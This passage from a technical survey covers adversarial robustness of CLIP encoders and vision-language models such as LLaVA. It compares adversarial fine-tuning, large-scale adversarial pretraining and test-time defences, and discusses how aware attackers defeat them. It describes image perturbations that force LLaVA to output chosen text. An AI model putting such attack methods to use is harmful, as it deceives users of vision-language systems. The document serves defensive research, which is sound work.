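With the larger ViT-L/14, the caption-trained encoder appears to do worse than FARE under attack, averaging 24.7% to FARE's 25.5%, but the gap again comes from PCAM. On that dataset, FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack, while the caption-trained encoder fell from 60.7% to 28.4%. On the other 11 datasets, the caption-trained encoder averaged 24.3% under attack and FARE 23.5%.

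AdvFLYP changes the training images as well as the text. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training, so they used its original contrastive loss on a million image-text pairs from LAION. The attack perturbs all the images in a batch together to make the matching as hard as possible. The full version also penalises changes to the embeddings and to the predicted matches. The first penalty mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images, and the second mainly improved robustness.

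Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the full version of AdvFLYP averaged 37.7% accuracy over 14 datasets, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA and 21.0% for FARE. On unaltered images it scored 55.8%, between TeCoA's 51.4% and FARE's 59.5%. Training with a contrastive loss on ImageNet images with generated captions helped less than training on web images, which suggests that image variety matters. But Xing and colleagues trained only at 1/255 with two attack steps, and accuracy fell to 4.0% at 4/255.

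The newest of these methods, TRAG, aims the penalty more precisely. FARE penalises every direction in which an embedding can move equally. A method that instead keeps the predicted class probabilities close to CLIP's protects only the directions that separate the listed classes. Cui and colleagues estimate which other directions matter from the text encoder:

1. Take the name of each ImageNet class and compute how its text embedding responds to small changes in the vectors that represent its words.
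2. Treat the directions with the largest responses as those in which meaning is most likely to vary.
3. For each training picture, combine the results for the class names, giving more weight to names that the original CLIP considers similar to the picture.
4. Penalise movement of the image embedding most heavily in the resulting directions.

TRAG adds the penalty $\Delta^{\top}M_x\Delta$ to TeCoA's loss. Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the new embedding of the attacked picture and the original embedding of the clean one, both of length one, and the matrix $M_x$ contains the weights for picture $x$. If $M_x$ were the identity matrix, the penalty would be FARE's loss for embeddings of length one.

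Cui and colleagues compared seven methods on ViT-L/14, all trained and tested at 2/255. PMG-AFT and AGFT both use CLIP's own class probabilities to guide training, and QT-AFT is the caption method of Waseda and colleagues. TGA-ZSR, which preserves the parts of a picture that CLIP attends to, is left out of this table:

| Method | Average of 16 datasets | At 2/255 | COCO captions in LLaVA | At 2/255 |
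|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.1% | 40.0% | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 63.9% | 43.4% | 93.1 | 35.8 |
| AGFT | 67.4% | 46.8% | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| FARE | 69.1% | 45.0% | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| QT-AFT | 69.1% | 45.4% | 117.9 | 71.3 |
| TRAG | 70.8% | 49.5% | 116.2 | 73.5 |

AGFT is more robust than FARE as a classifier but does far worse inside LLaVA. Keeping the class probabilities right evidently doesn't keep the encoder's output usable by LLaVA's language model. For repairing a finished VLM, keeping the encoder's embeddings close to the originals matters more than a few points of classification accuracy.

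TRAG leads in these tests, but its elaborate weights explain only some of that lead. On the smaller ViT-B/32, the same training procedure with a plain equal penalty scored 58.7% on unaltered images and 34.4% under attack. TRAG scored 59.6% and 35.1%, and FARE scored 57.1% and 29.3%. Most of the gain in robustness over FARE therefore came from the rest of the procedure. Training TRAG took about four hours on two consumer graphics cards, compared with three hours for FARE.

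Rankings also change from one paper to the next. Xing and colleagues found FARE 11 points less robust than TeCoA at a perturbation budget of 1/255, while Cui and colleagues found them equally robust at that budget. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned every method on the same image-text pairs, AdvFLYP classified both unaltered and attacked images slightly less accurately than FARE. In Xing and colleagues' tests, TGA-ZSR's accuracy was 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, a collapse that neither of the other two papers found. Differences in how each team trained its rivals' methods could easily account for a lead of a few points.

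The same comparison tested SigLIP directly, whereas most earlier evidence about it was indirect. Given a photograph, an ordinary SigLIP ViT-B/16 picked a correct caption from the Flickr30k collection 88.3% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time after a PGD attack at 2/255. Fine-tuning with TRAG raised accuracy under attack to 62.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 4 points. On this task, SigLIP is about as fragile as CLIP, and the same fine-tuning works on it.

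### Training against attacks from the start

Fine-tuning uses a few million attacked images at most. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues introduced AdvXL, an early attempt to train on far more. They trained vision transformers on up to about a billion web images, using a frozen CLIP text encoder in place of class labels.

Starting with small images and weak attacks made this training practical. In the first and longest stage, the images were usually 112 pixels wide and the attack used one or two steps. A much shorter second stage used ImageNet images at 224 pixels and three attack steps. For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, using smaller images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. Leaving out the second stage lowered it by another 13 points.

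Their results are among the few that vary network size, data and length of training separately. The accuracies are for ImageNet, with 20 steps of PGD at 4/255:

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen in the first stage, counting repeats | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
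| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With the number of training images held fixed, more varied data added 1.4 points of robust accuracy to ViT-L/16. Training three times as long then added another 2.2 points. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone but 2.2 with the larger dataset, so a big network needs enough data before its size helps. Size and data helped much more consistently here than in encoders that never train on attacks, where they sometimes hurt.

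The largest AdvXL network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, up from a previous best of 59.6%. But AdvXL's final training stage uses ImageNet's labels, so these networks are ImageNet classifiers, and their scores aren't comparable with zero-shot accuracy.

ΔCLIP ("delta CLIP") leaves out that final stage and stays a zero-shot model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained its image encoder from scratch with CLIP's contrastive loss on attacked images from DataComp-1B. The text encoder, which had trained on clean pairs, stayed frozen. Half the captions came from the web and half from a captioning model, and an extra loss trained the system to write captions. Training had three stages:

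| Stage | Picture width | Attack | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 steps at 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 steps at 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 steps at 8/255 | 128 million |

That is more than 2,000 times as many attacked images as FARE uses. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

The next table compares the result with the fine-tuned encoders. The last two columns show averages over nine datasets that are not variants of ImageNet, including CIFAR-10 and a dataset of pet breeds. TeCoA and FARE are the versions trained at 4/255.

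| Encoder | ImageNet | At 4/255 | Nine other datasets | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

ΔCLIP matches ordinary CLIP on unaltered images and is more than twice as robust as the fine-tuned encoders on datasets other than ImageNet. The gap is largest in identifying car models, where ΔCLIP keeps 88.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.7% for FARE. This is strong evidence that telling similar objects apart doesn't require extreme sensitivity to pixels.

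### What made the difference?

ΔCLIP differs from FARE in the number and source of attacked images, the captions, the network size, the resolution and the strength of the training attack. Wang and colleagues don't test these differences separately, but other experiments give a rough idea of how much each can explain.

ΔCLIP uses a larger network (ViT-H/14) than its rivals (ViT-L/14). In the AdvXL experiments, going from L to H added at most about 2 points. Malik and colleagues also found only a small gain when they tested two encoders inside LLaVA, as described below.

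The AdvXL study lists an earlier robust classifier, a ConvNeXt-L, that kept 57.7% accuracy under attack with 224-pixel images and 59.4% with 320-pixel images. The network and its training were the same in both cases, so the higher resolution alone added 1.7 points.

In fine-tuning experiments by Waseda and colleagues, replacing labels with captions improved robust accuracy by 2.5 points. For ΔCLIP, the only evidence is a remark that the captioning loss helped in early trials. Nobody seems to have trained the same encoder with and without the generated captions.

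These effects may not be additive, but together they fall well short of ΔCLIP's lead over FARE under attack, which is 25 points on ImageNet and 32 points on the other datasets. The best-supported explanation for the rest of the lead is the number and variety of attacked images, though the stronger attack in the last stage may also have helped.

Malik and colleagues come closest to holding size and resolution fixed. They put several robust encoders into LLaVA, all at 336 pixels, and ran the full series of APGD attacks at 8/255. The scores are averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. "Web pairs" means contrastive training on attacked web images with captions:

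| Encoder | Training against attacks | Captions | At 8/255 | Answers | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | ImageNet fine-tuning | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | web pairs, then ImageNet labels | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL ViT-L/14 | web pairs only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

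The FARE encoder and the last encoder in the table have the same architecture and input image size, but the last one, which had web-scale training, has a caption score under attack three times as high. Switching to a ViT-H/14 with the same kind of training raised the score only from 41.6 to 44.2. Some of the advantage over FARE may come from the language model, because Malik and colleagues retrained LLaVA with the new encoders, whereas they describe FARE as a method that swaps into a finished model.

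They conclude that robustness carries over to VLMs much better from adversarial pretraining on images and text than on images alone. Their evidence about image-only pretraining is thin. The only image-only encoder they put into LLaVA is the ViT-B/16, which is much smaller than the others and was trained only on ImageNet, so its poor scores could come from its size, its data or the lack of text. A fair test would need an image-only encoder trained on a billion adversarially perturbed images.

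The two AdvXL encoders provide better evidence that training on language helps. The larger one should do better, but it scored lower on every average because its last stage of training used ImageNet labels. The loss is greatest when LLaVA has to read text in images. On TextVQA, accuracy on unaltered images was 42.9% with CLIP, 39.0% with the encoder trained only on web image-text pairs, and 21.0% with the one that finished on ImageNet labels. Training on labels for a thousand kinds of object does little to preserve what an encoder has learned about writing. *Robust-LLaVA*, a forerunner of this study, found a similar loss with the label-trained encoders, even though they roughly doubled FARE's caption scores under attack.

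### The price on difficult photographs

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures can hide the damage from fine-tuning. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that an older classifier got wrong, often because the object is small, half hidden or in an odd setting. Wang and colleagues tested their encoder and its rivals on it and on ObjectNet:

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
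| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.8% | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% |

TeCoA loses less than a point on ImageNet but 51 points on ImageNet-A. Both fine-tuned encoders started from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so fine-tuning caused the whole drop. At most part of it can come from overfitting to ImageNet, the explanation Wang and colleagues give, which is that ImageNet has far less variety than CLIP's original training set. AdvFLYP fine-tunes on a million web pictures, and its encoder still fell from 29.7% to 13.3% on ImageNet-A, even though it was trained against perturbations of only 1/255. A million pictures may be too few, or resisting attacks may make small and half-hidden objects harder to recognise.

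The accuracy ΔCLIP lost to adversarial training is harder to judge because there is no otherwise identical model trained without it. ΔCLIP scores 46.1% on ImageNet-A, 25 points below OpenAI's encoder but about the same as an ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M, so some of the gap must come from OpenAI's private training data. However, ΔCLIP is a larger network with a higher resolution, and higher resolution alone raised OpenAI's encoder from 70.8% to 77.5%. An ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same DataComp images would probably score higher than ΔCLIP, but the difference, which would measure the accuracy lost to adversarial training, is unknown.

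ΔCLIP still does poorly on satellite images. On EuroSAT, its accuracy is 37.8% without an attack, about 25 points below either ordinary CLIP model. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy falls to 5.0%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

Adversarial fine-tuning can also improve an encoder on unaltered images. On the image-similarity task in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, FARE raised the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 from 85.1% to 91.1%, and TeCoA to 91.0%. FARE needs no text encoder, so it also works on DINO. The FARE-tuned DINO was much more robust to attack and slightly more accurate on unaltered images (90.9% against 90.2%). DINOv2 improved as well.

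This makes sense if the fine-tuned encoders depend less on faint patterns that people don't notice, and a reconstruction test supports the idea. The experimenters started from a grey picture and adjusted its pixels so that its embedding would match that of a photograph. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but was a recognisable picture of the same subject with the fine-tuned version. However, matching human judgements of similarity is a narrow skill, and the same kind of training lowers accuracy on most classification datasets.

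### Training the whole vision-language model

Developers who can't replace the encoder can try training the rest of the VLM to cope with attacks, but two attempts with ordinary CLIP had poor results. Malik and colleagues' attempt in LLaVA reduced caption quality and lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 54.5% to 36.5%. Wang and colleagues report that their own attempt "completely crashed".

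A likely reason is that an attack on a fragile encoder can replace almost all the information about the picture that reaches the language model. If the language model is still trained to produce the correct caption, it can lower its loss only by relying less on the visual vectors, which also makes its answers about unaltered pictures worse.

The same training helps when the encoder is already robust. Starting from the AdvXL ViT-L/14, Malik and colleagues raised the average caption score under the strongest attack from 41.6 to 43.5, and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On unaltered images, the caption score fell slightly, from 96.1 to 92.1, and accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. Most of the robustness therefore came from the encoder, and training the rest of the model added a little.

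Wang and colleagues found much the same with ΔCLIP. The table gives scores on COCO captions and VQAv2 questions. In the last row, the whole model also trained on images attacked at 8/255:

| Model | Captions | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | Answers | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
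| LLaVA with ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

With ΔCLIP as its encoder, LLaVA keeps five-sixths of its caption score under attack at 4/255 and describes unaltered pictures about as well as the ordinary version. It is hardly more likely to report objects that aren't there (its POPE score is 84.8, against 85.9). Adversarially training the rest of the model as well helps mainly at 8/255, and lowers the caption score on unaltered pictures by about 11 points.

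The two teams disagree about whether to keep training the encoder at this stage. Malik and colleagues found that updating it lowered the caption score under the strongest attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues updated it, but at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, which may have been slow enough to preserve what it had learned.

Attacks on the repaired models also look different. Wang and colleagues tried to make their most robust version of LLaVA write a chosen sentence, using perturbations of up to 16/255. They succeeded in 3.3% of attempts, compared with 100% for ordinary LLaVA. Some of the perturbations computed against their adversarially trained models contained shapes resembling parts of the sentence, although the attacker had put no letters there. With faint patterns no longer effective, the attack had apparently begun to produce visible words in the image.

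## Can CLIP be defended without retraining?

CLIP can be partly defended without retraining if the attacker doesn't account for the defence when computing the perturbation. Defences that leave CLIP's weights unchanged have raised its average accuracy under attacks of 1/255 from about 3% to 39% or more, while lowering its accuracy on unaltered images by only about 2 percentage points. They require extra computation for every image, and an attacker who knows of the defence can often get around it.

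These are called test-time defences because they act when a picture arrives. They differ in what they change:

| What changes | How the defence works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Classifies altered copies, or adds a second perturbation | Test-time counterattack (TTC) |
| The text prompt | Adjusts the class descriptions separately for each picture | R-TPT |
| The embedding | Moves the embedding towards a more typical one | CLIPure |

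In most of the tests below, the attacker has CLIP's weights and computes the perturbation on plain CLIP, without knowing that a defence will be applied to the image afterwards. This makes the scores hard to compare with those of adversarially fine-tuned encoders, whose attackers use the gradients of the defended encoder itself. In one comparison by Xing and colleagues, TTC kept 39.2% accuracy and a TeCoA encoder 26.5%, but only the attack on TeCoA took the defence into account.

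### Altered copies of the picture

Cropping or flipping an image disrupts the alignment between an adversarial perturbation and the encoder's gradients. *ATAC* (2025) notes that CLIP's embeddings of ordinary images stay fairly stable under flips, rotations and colour changes, while attacks are highly sensitive to them. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) exploits this by classifying several altered copies of an image and combining the predictions.

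Xing and colleagues tested TTE with nine flipped and cropped copies of each image. When an attacker unaware of the defence ran ten steps of PGD at 1/255, TTE raised CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 33.3%, with no loss on unaltered images. But the result varied by about 4 points from run to run, and at 4/255 accuracy with TTE was only 7.8%.

Random changes to the picture also help defend vision-language models (VLMs). Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to pictures before passing them to VLMs with ordinary encoders. The attacker had the model's weights and gradients but didn't know about the transformations. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered pictures. The comparison favors the transformations, since the robust models had no step hidden from the attacker. The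 result is still informative because changing only the picture was enough to counter a perturbation computed through the language model as well. Malik and colleagues conclude that the attack does its damage mainly in the visual vectors, which agrees with the evidence from swapping encoders.

The loss on unaltered pictures is small, but it may be larger on harder tasks, since strong random noise made Han and colleagues' web agents fail many of their ordinary tasks.

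### Falsely stable images

TTC builds on the finding, mentioned earlier, that a little random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little. Xing and colleagues call such images "falsely stable". For a picture x and random noise n, they measure the movement relative to the embedding's length:

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

Adding a little noise to an attacked image did not undo the attack, contrary to what one would expect, in experiments on 100 images from each of 16 datasets using iterative attacks such as PGD.

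Their explanation starts from a linear approximation. For small noise, the embedding moves by about $J n$, where the matrix J holds the effect of each pixel value on each number in the embedding. If the noise values are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the root-mean-square size of this movement is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2}$$

A low τ therefore means that the encoder is less steep on average around the attacked image. Xing and colleagues argue that PGD has moved the image in the direction where the encoder responds most, and that random noise has almost no component in that direction. This explanation has less support than the observation itself, because noise added to an ordinary photograph also has almost no component in any particular direction, so the argument doesn't explain why the attacked image should be more stable than the photograph.

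Whether attacked images are more sensitive to small noise than ordinary ones may depend on the kind of model. Hedge Defense, an older method, relies on the finding that they are, but it was applied to adversarially trained networks.

### The counterattack

TTC uses the encoder to compute a second perturbation, the counterattack, which pushes the embedding away from wherever the attacker put it:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the picture and compute τ.
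2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the picture as ordinary and classify it with the noise still on it.
3. If τ is lower, treat the picture as falsely stable. Starting from the noise, take two PGD steps that increase the distance between the new embedding and the one the picture arrived with, keeping every change within 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with more weight on the later ones. At the default setting the weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%.
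5. Add this average to the original input and classify the result.

The third step is an ordinary embedding attack, used here for defence. The defender doesn't know the right answer, so the counterattack only moves the embedding away from a position that is probably wrong. Random noise of the same strength did almost nothing, so the size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain why the counterattack helps.

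Xing and colleagues compared TTC with that noise, with TTE and with two older defences that also add a perturbation. Anti-adversary strengthens the match with the class that CLIP already favours, and Hedge Defense raises the loss for all the classes together. These are average accuracies over 16 datasets under ten-step PGD, by an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know of the defence:

| Defence | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 4/255 |
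|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| TTE | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| Anti-adversary | about 57.3% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| TTC, two steps | 59.75% | 39.17% | not given |
| TTC, five steps | 55.99% | not given | 20.63% |

At 1/255, TTC raises accuracy under attack by 36.47 points and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 1.76 points. Its lead over TTE at 1/255 is about 6 points, not much more than TTE's variation between runs. The lead is clearer at 4/255. TTC also kept 38.17% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack at 1/255, again with an attacker unaware of the defense.

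TTC's effect on accuracy for unaltered images varies widely between datasets. On EuroSAT's satellite pictures, accuracy rose from 42.59% to 53.24%, but random noise alone produced exactly the same rise, so the counterattack did not cause it. Excluding EuroSAT, TTC's average accuracy loss is about 2.6 points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.69% to 49.39%, though noise alone barely changed it. The test in step 2 must have misclassified many ordinary photographs as attacked.

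Xing and colleagues found that raising the threshold in that test from 0.1 to 0.4 increased TTC's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 18.14% to 44.52%, but reduced its accuracy on unaltered images from 61.46% to 47.75%.

Stronger attacks call for more counterattack steps, which further reduce accuracy on unaltered images. With the five steps used against 4/255 attacks, ImageNet accuracy fell to 34.00% on unaltered images and was 12.68% under attack. Average accuracy under attack at that budget was 20.6% across all datasets, but this includes 47.39% on PCAM, where guessing scores about 50%. Without PCAM, the average is 18.8%. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when the attacker's budget is unknown, as it usually is.

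The paper doesn't report the time per image. Judging by its algorithm, an image that triggers the counterattack needs at least four forward passes and two backward passes through the encoder, while plain CLIP needs one forward pass.

### Orthogonal counterattacks

Jiang, Dong and colleagues argued in *Diversifying Counterattacks* (November 2025) that TTC searches too narrowly. TTC follows the gradient of the embedding distance, whereas the attacker followed the gradient of the classification loss, so the steps that most increase the distance may not undo the attack. Their method, Directional Orthogonal Counterattack (DOC), adds some randomness to the search.

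Let g be the gradient of the embedding distance, scaled to length one. DOC draws a random vector, removes the part that points along g, and scales the remainder $r_\perp$ to length one. The direction of the step is then

$$d=g+\lambda r_\perp,\qquad m\leftarrow\mu m+(1-\mu)d$$

where m carries over part of the earlier steps as momentum. Each pixel value moves in the direction of m's sign, within the same limit of 4/255 as in TTC. The best values of λ were around 0.05. Since only signs count, so small an addition mostly affects pixel values whose gradient is close to zero.

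DOC also replaces TTC's yes-or-no test. It adds noise to several copies of the picture, averages how far their embeddings turn, and uses the result to set the strength of the counterattack on a continuous scale. (The paper describes stable images as the clean ones, which contradicts TTC, but its formula gives stable images the stronger counterattack, as TTC does.)

Jiang and colleagues ran both methods on the same 16 datasets. They used standard attacks and report none designed around the counterattack:

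| Attack | TTC | DOC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 21.2% | 31.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4/255 | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 22.0% | 25.9% |

With the settings used against 4/255 attacks, accuracy on unaltered images was 58.3% for DOC and 55.6% for TTC. DOC combines a new search with a new test. Adding only the search to TTC raised accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 21.4% to 31.8% but slightly lowered it on unaltered images. Adding only the test raised accuracy by 2.6 points on unaltered images and 1.9 points under attack. The search's random direction and momentum each seem to add about 4 points.

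AutoAttack normally lowers a model's accuracy more than PGD does, but TTC's accuracy was about the same under both. An attack that is stronger against plain CLIP is evidently not always harder to undo, so running a standard attack for longer is a poor way to test a defence like TTC.

Other papers extend the counterattack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* guides it with several views of the image. *FPT-Noise* (2025) fits the noise to the frequencies in each image. It reports an average gain of 52.41 points under ten-step PGD at 1/255 by an attacker unaware of the defence, and a loss of 1.12 points on unaltered images. It uses two counterattack steps regardless of the attack's strength, which would remove one of TTC's practical problems.

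### Adjusting the text prompt

*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the picture's pixels unchanged and adjusts the words "a photo of a" that precede each class name. The text encoder represents these words as vectors, which the method can change slightly even if the results match no real words. An earlier method, TPT (test-time prompt tuning), did this to help CLIP with unusual pictures that had not been attacked.

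TPT classifies many altered copies of a picture and tunes the prompt to make their average prediction more certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. With $p_b$ for the prediction on copy b and $\bar p$ for the average over B copies, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}H(p_b)+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)$$

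The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual copies. The second measures how much they disagree with their average, and under attack it does harm. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets 99% for "dog", while two cropped copies have escaped most of the attack and give "cat" 60% each. The average still favours "dog", at about 60%, so reducing the disagreement pulls the two better predictions towards the wrong answer. R-TPT drops that part. For each picture it does the following:

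1. Make a batch of 64 views of the picture with random distortions.
2. Classify them all and keep the views with the lowest entropy.
3. Change the prompt's vectors by one gradient step that lowers the average entropy of those views.
4. Give every view a weight based on how similar its embedding is to those of its nearest neighbours. The attacked original usually lies far from the rest and gets almost no weight.
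5. Combine the predictions using these weights.

Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. They computed the attack on CLIP before any tuning, assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The table averages seven datasets and leaves out an eighth, of aircraft models, because its published scores are the same with and without the attack, even for undefended CLIP.

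| Method | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| TPT | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain average over the views | 63.4% | 35.2% |
| R-TPT | 66.4% | 43.7% |

Most of the protection comes from combining the altered views, not from tuning the prompt. Sheng and colleagues tested the two parts separately on ImageNet and four variants, using a CLIP ResNet-50 and seven-step PGD at 1/255, again with an attacker unaware of the defense. Tuning the prompt without combining the views raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 0.7%. Averaging the views without tuning raised it to 29.5%, and the full method, R-TPT, reached 35.4%. Tuning helps more on unattacked pictures, where averaging alone lowers CLIP's accuracy by 1.5 points and R-TPT raises it by 2.9.

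R-TPT took 0.58 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Using 16 views cut the time to 0.20 seconds and lowered accuracy under attack on a dataset of human actions only from 41.0% to 40.0%. Training a prompt against attacks on the same dataset took a one-time 208 seconds, with four labelled examples per class. R-TPT with 16 views exceeds that total after about 1,000 images, but it needs no labels or fixed set of classes.

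Later methods keep the same basic design. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores the quality of each view so it needs fewer, and *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the encoder's attention to choose the views.

### Cleaning the embedding

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Most versions clean the pixels with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, which is slow. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) instead cleans the embedding, which has far fewer numbers than the picture. It estimates how typical the embedding is of ordinary images and adjusts it in ten steps to make it more typical. At each step it scales the embedding to length one, because CLIP uses only its direction.

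CLIPure estimates an embedding's typicality in one of two ways. CLIPure-Cos uses the embedding's cosine similarity to the text "a photo of a.", with no class name. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model that works on CLIP embeddings, taken from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. It adds noise to the embedding and measures how well the model predicts that noise. A small error suggests a typical embedding, so each step moves the embedding in the direction that reduces the error.

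The first published scores were very high, but a coding mistake had hidden the defence's gradients from the attack, and a later version of the paper withdraws the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues then used the gradient-free Square Attack, which doesn't require knowledge of the defence. The accuracies below are averages over 13 datasets, and the times are for CIFAR-10 images on an RTX 4090:

| Method | Unaltered images | Square Attack, 8/255 | Seconds per image |
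|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.5% | 3.6% | 0.00036 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 73.5% | 3.6% | 0.00041 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 71.1% | 59.9% | 0.01 |

CLIPure-Cos is fast but gives no protection. Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to its step size of 30, which is very large for an embedding of length one. The gradient of cosine similarity is perpendicular to the embedding, so a large step turns it sharply. If the embedding starts with a similarity of 0.2 to the text, the first step turns it by about 88 degrees, past the text, and the second turns it back by about 79. After ten steps it points roughly where it started, so the predictions hardly change.

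CLIPure-Diff does much better in this test, though an attack that approximates its gradients cut its accuracy to 0.1%. Its noise may partly explain why it resists Square Attack, which compares outputs for slightly different pictures and may be less reliable when outputs for the same picture vary. CLIPure-Diff takes about 28 times as long as plain CLIP but is much faster than DiffPure, a pixel-cleaning method that took 2.22 seconds per image on the same card.

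### Which of them works best?

The tables above can't be combined into one ranking, because they use different encoders, datasets and attacks. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares several of these defences on the same images. R-TPT was more accurate under attack than TTC and TTE on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Caltech101.

Anti-adversary also beat TTC on those five datasets, but in Xing and colleagues' tests it lost to TTC on all 16 datasets, usually by a wide margin. The two comparisons evidently used different encoders, since plain CLIP classified 68.1% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly in the newer one and 59.7% in the older one. TTC's threshold and number of steps also need to suit the encoder and the attack. Because the rankings are this unstable, a defence's lead in its developers' tests is weak evidence of how well it would do on another version of CLIP.

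## Do these defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Mostly they don't hold. In published tests, test-time defences for CLIP lost from about a third to more than nine-tenths of their robust accuracy when the attack took the defence into account. The smallest loss came from an attack that ignored part of the defence. The papers that introduced test-time counterattack (TTC) and its successor DOC report no results against an informed attacker.

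### Attacking the wrong system

The usual test computes a perturbation for plain CLIP, then checks whether the defended system still gets the picture right. Let f give plain CLIP's class scores and F those of the whole defended system. An uninformed attacker and an informed one solve different problems:

$$\delta_{\text{plain}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),\qquad\delta_{\text{informed}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)\big]$$

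The average, 𝔼, is over any random choices the defence makes. Robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget, but the usual test tries only $\delta_{\text{plain}}$, which was chosen to attack plain CLIP. The test is in effect a transfer attack, and a failed transfer is only weak evidence that a direct attack on the defended system would fail.

A direct attack can also fail because a defence makes the gradient useless without making the model any more stable, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, raising a value from 100 to 101 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a value from 111 to 113 still changes the rounded value from 96 to 128.

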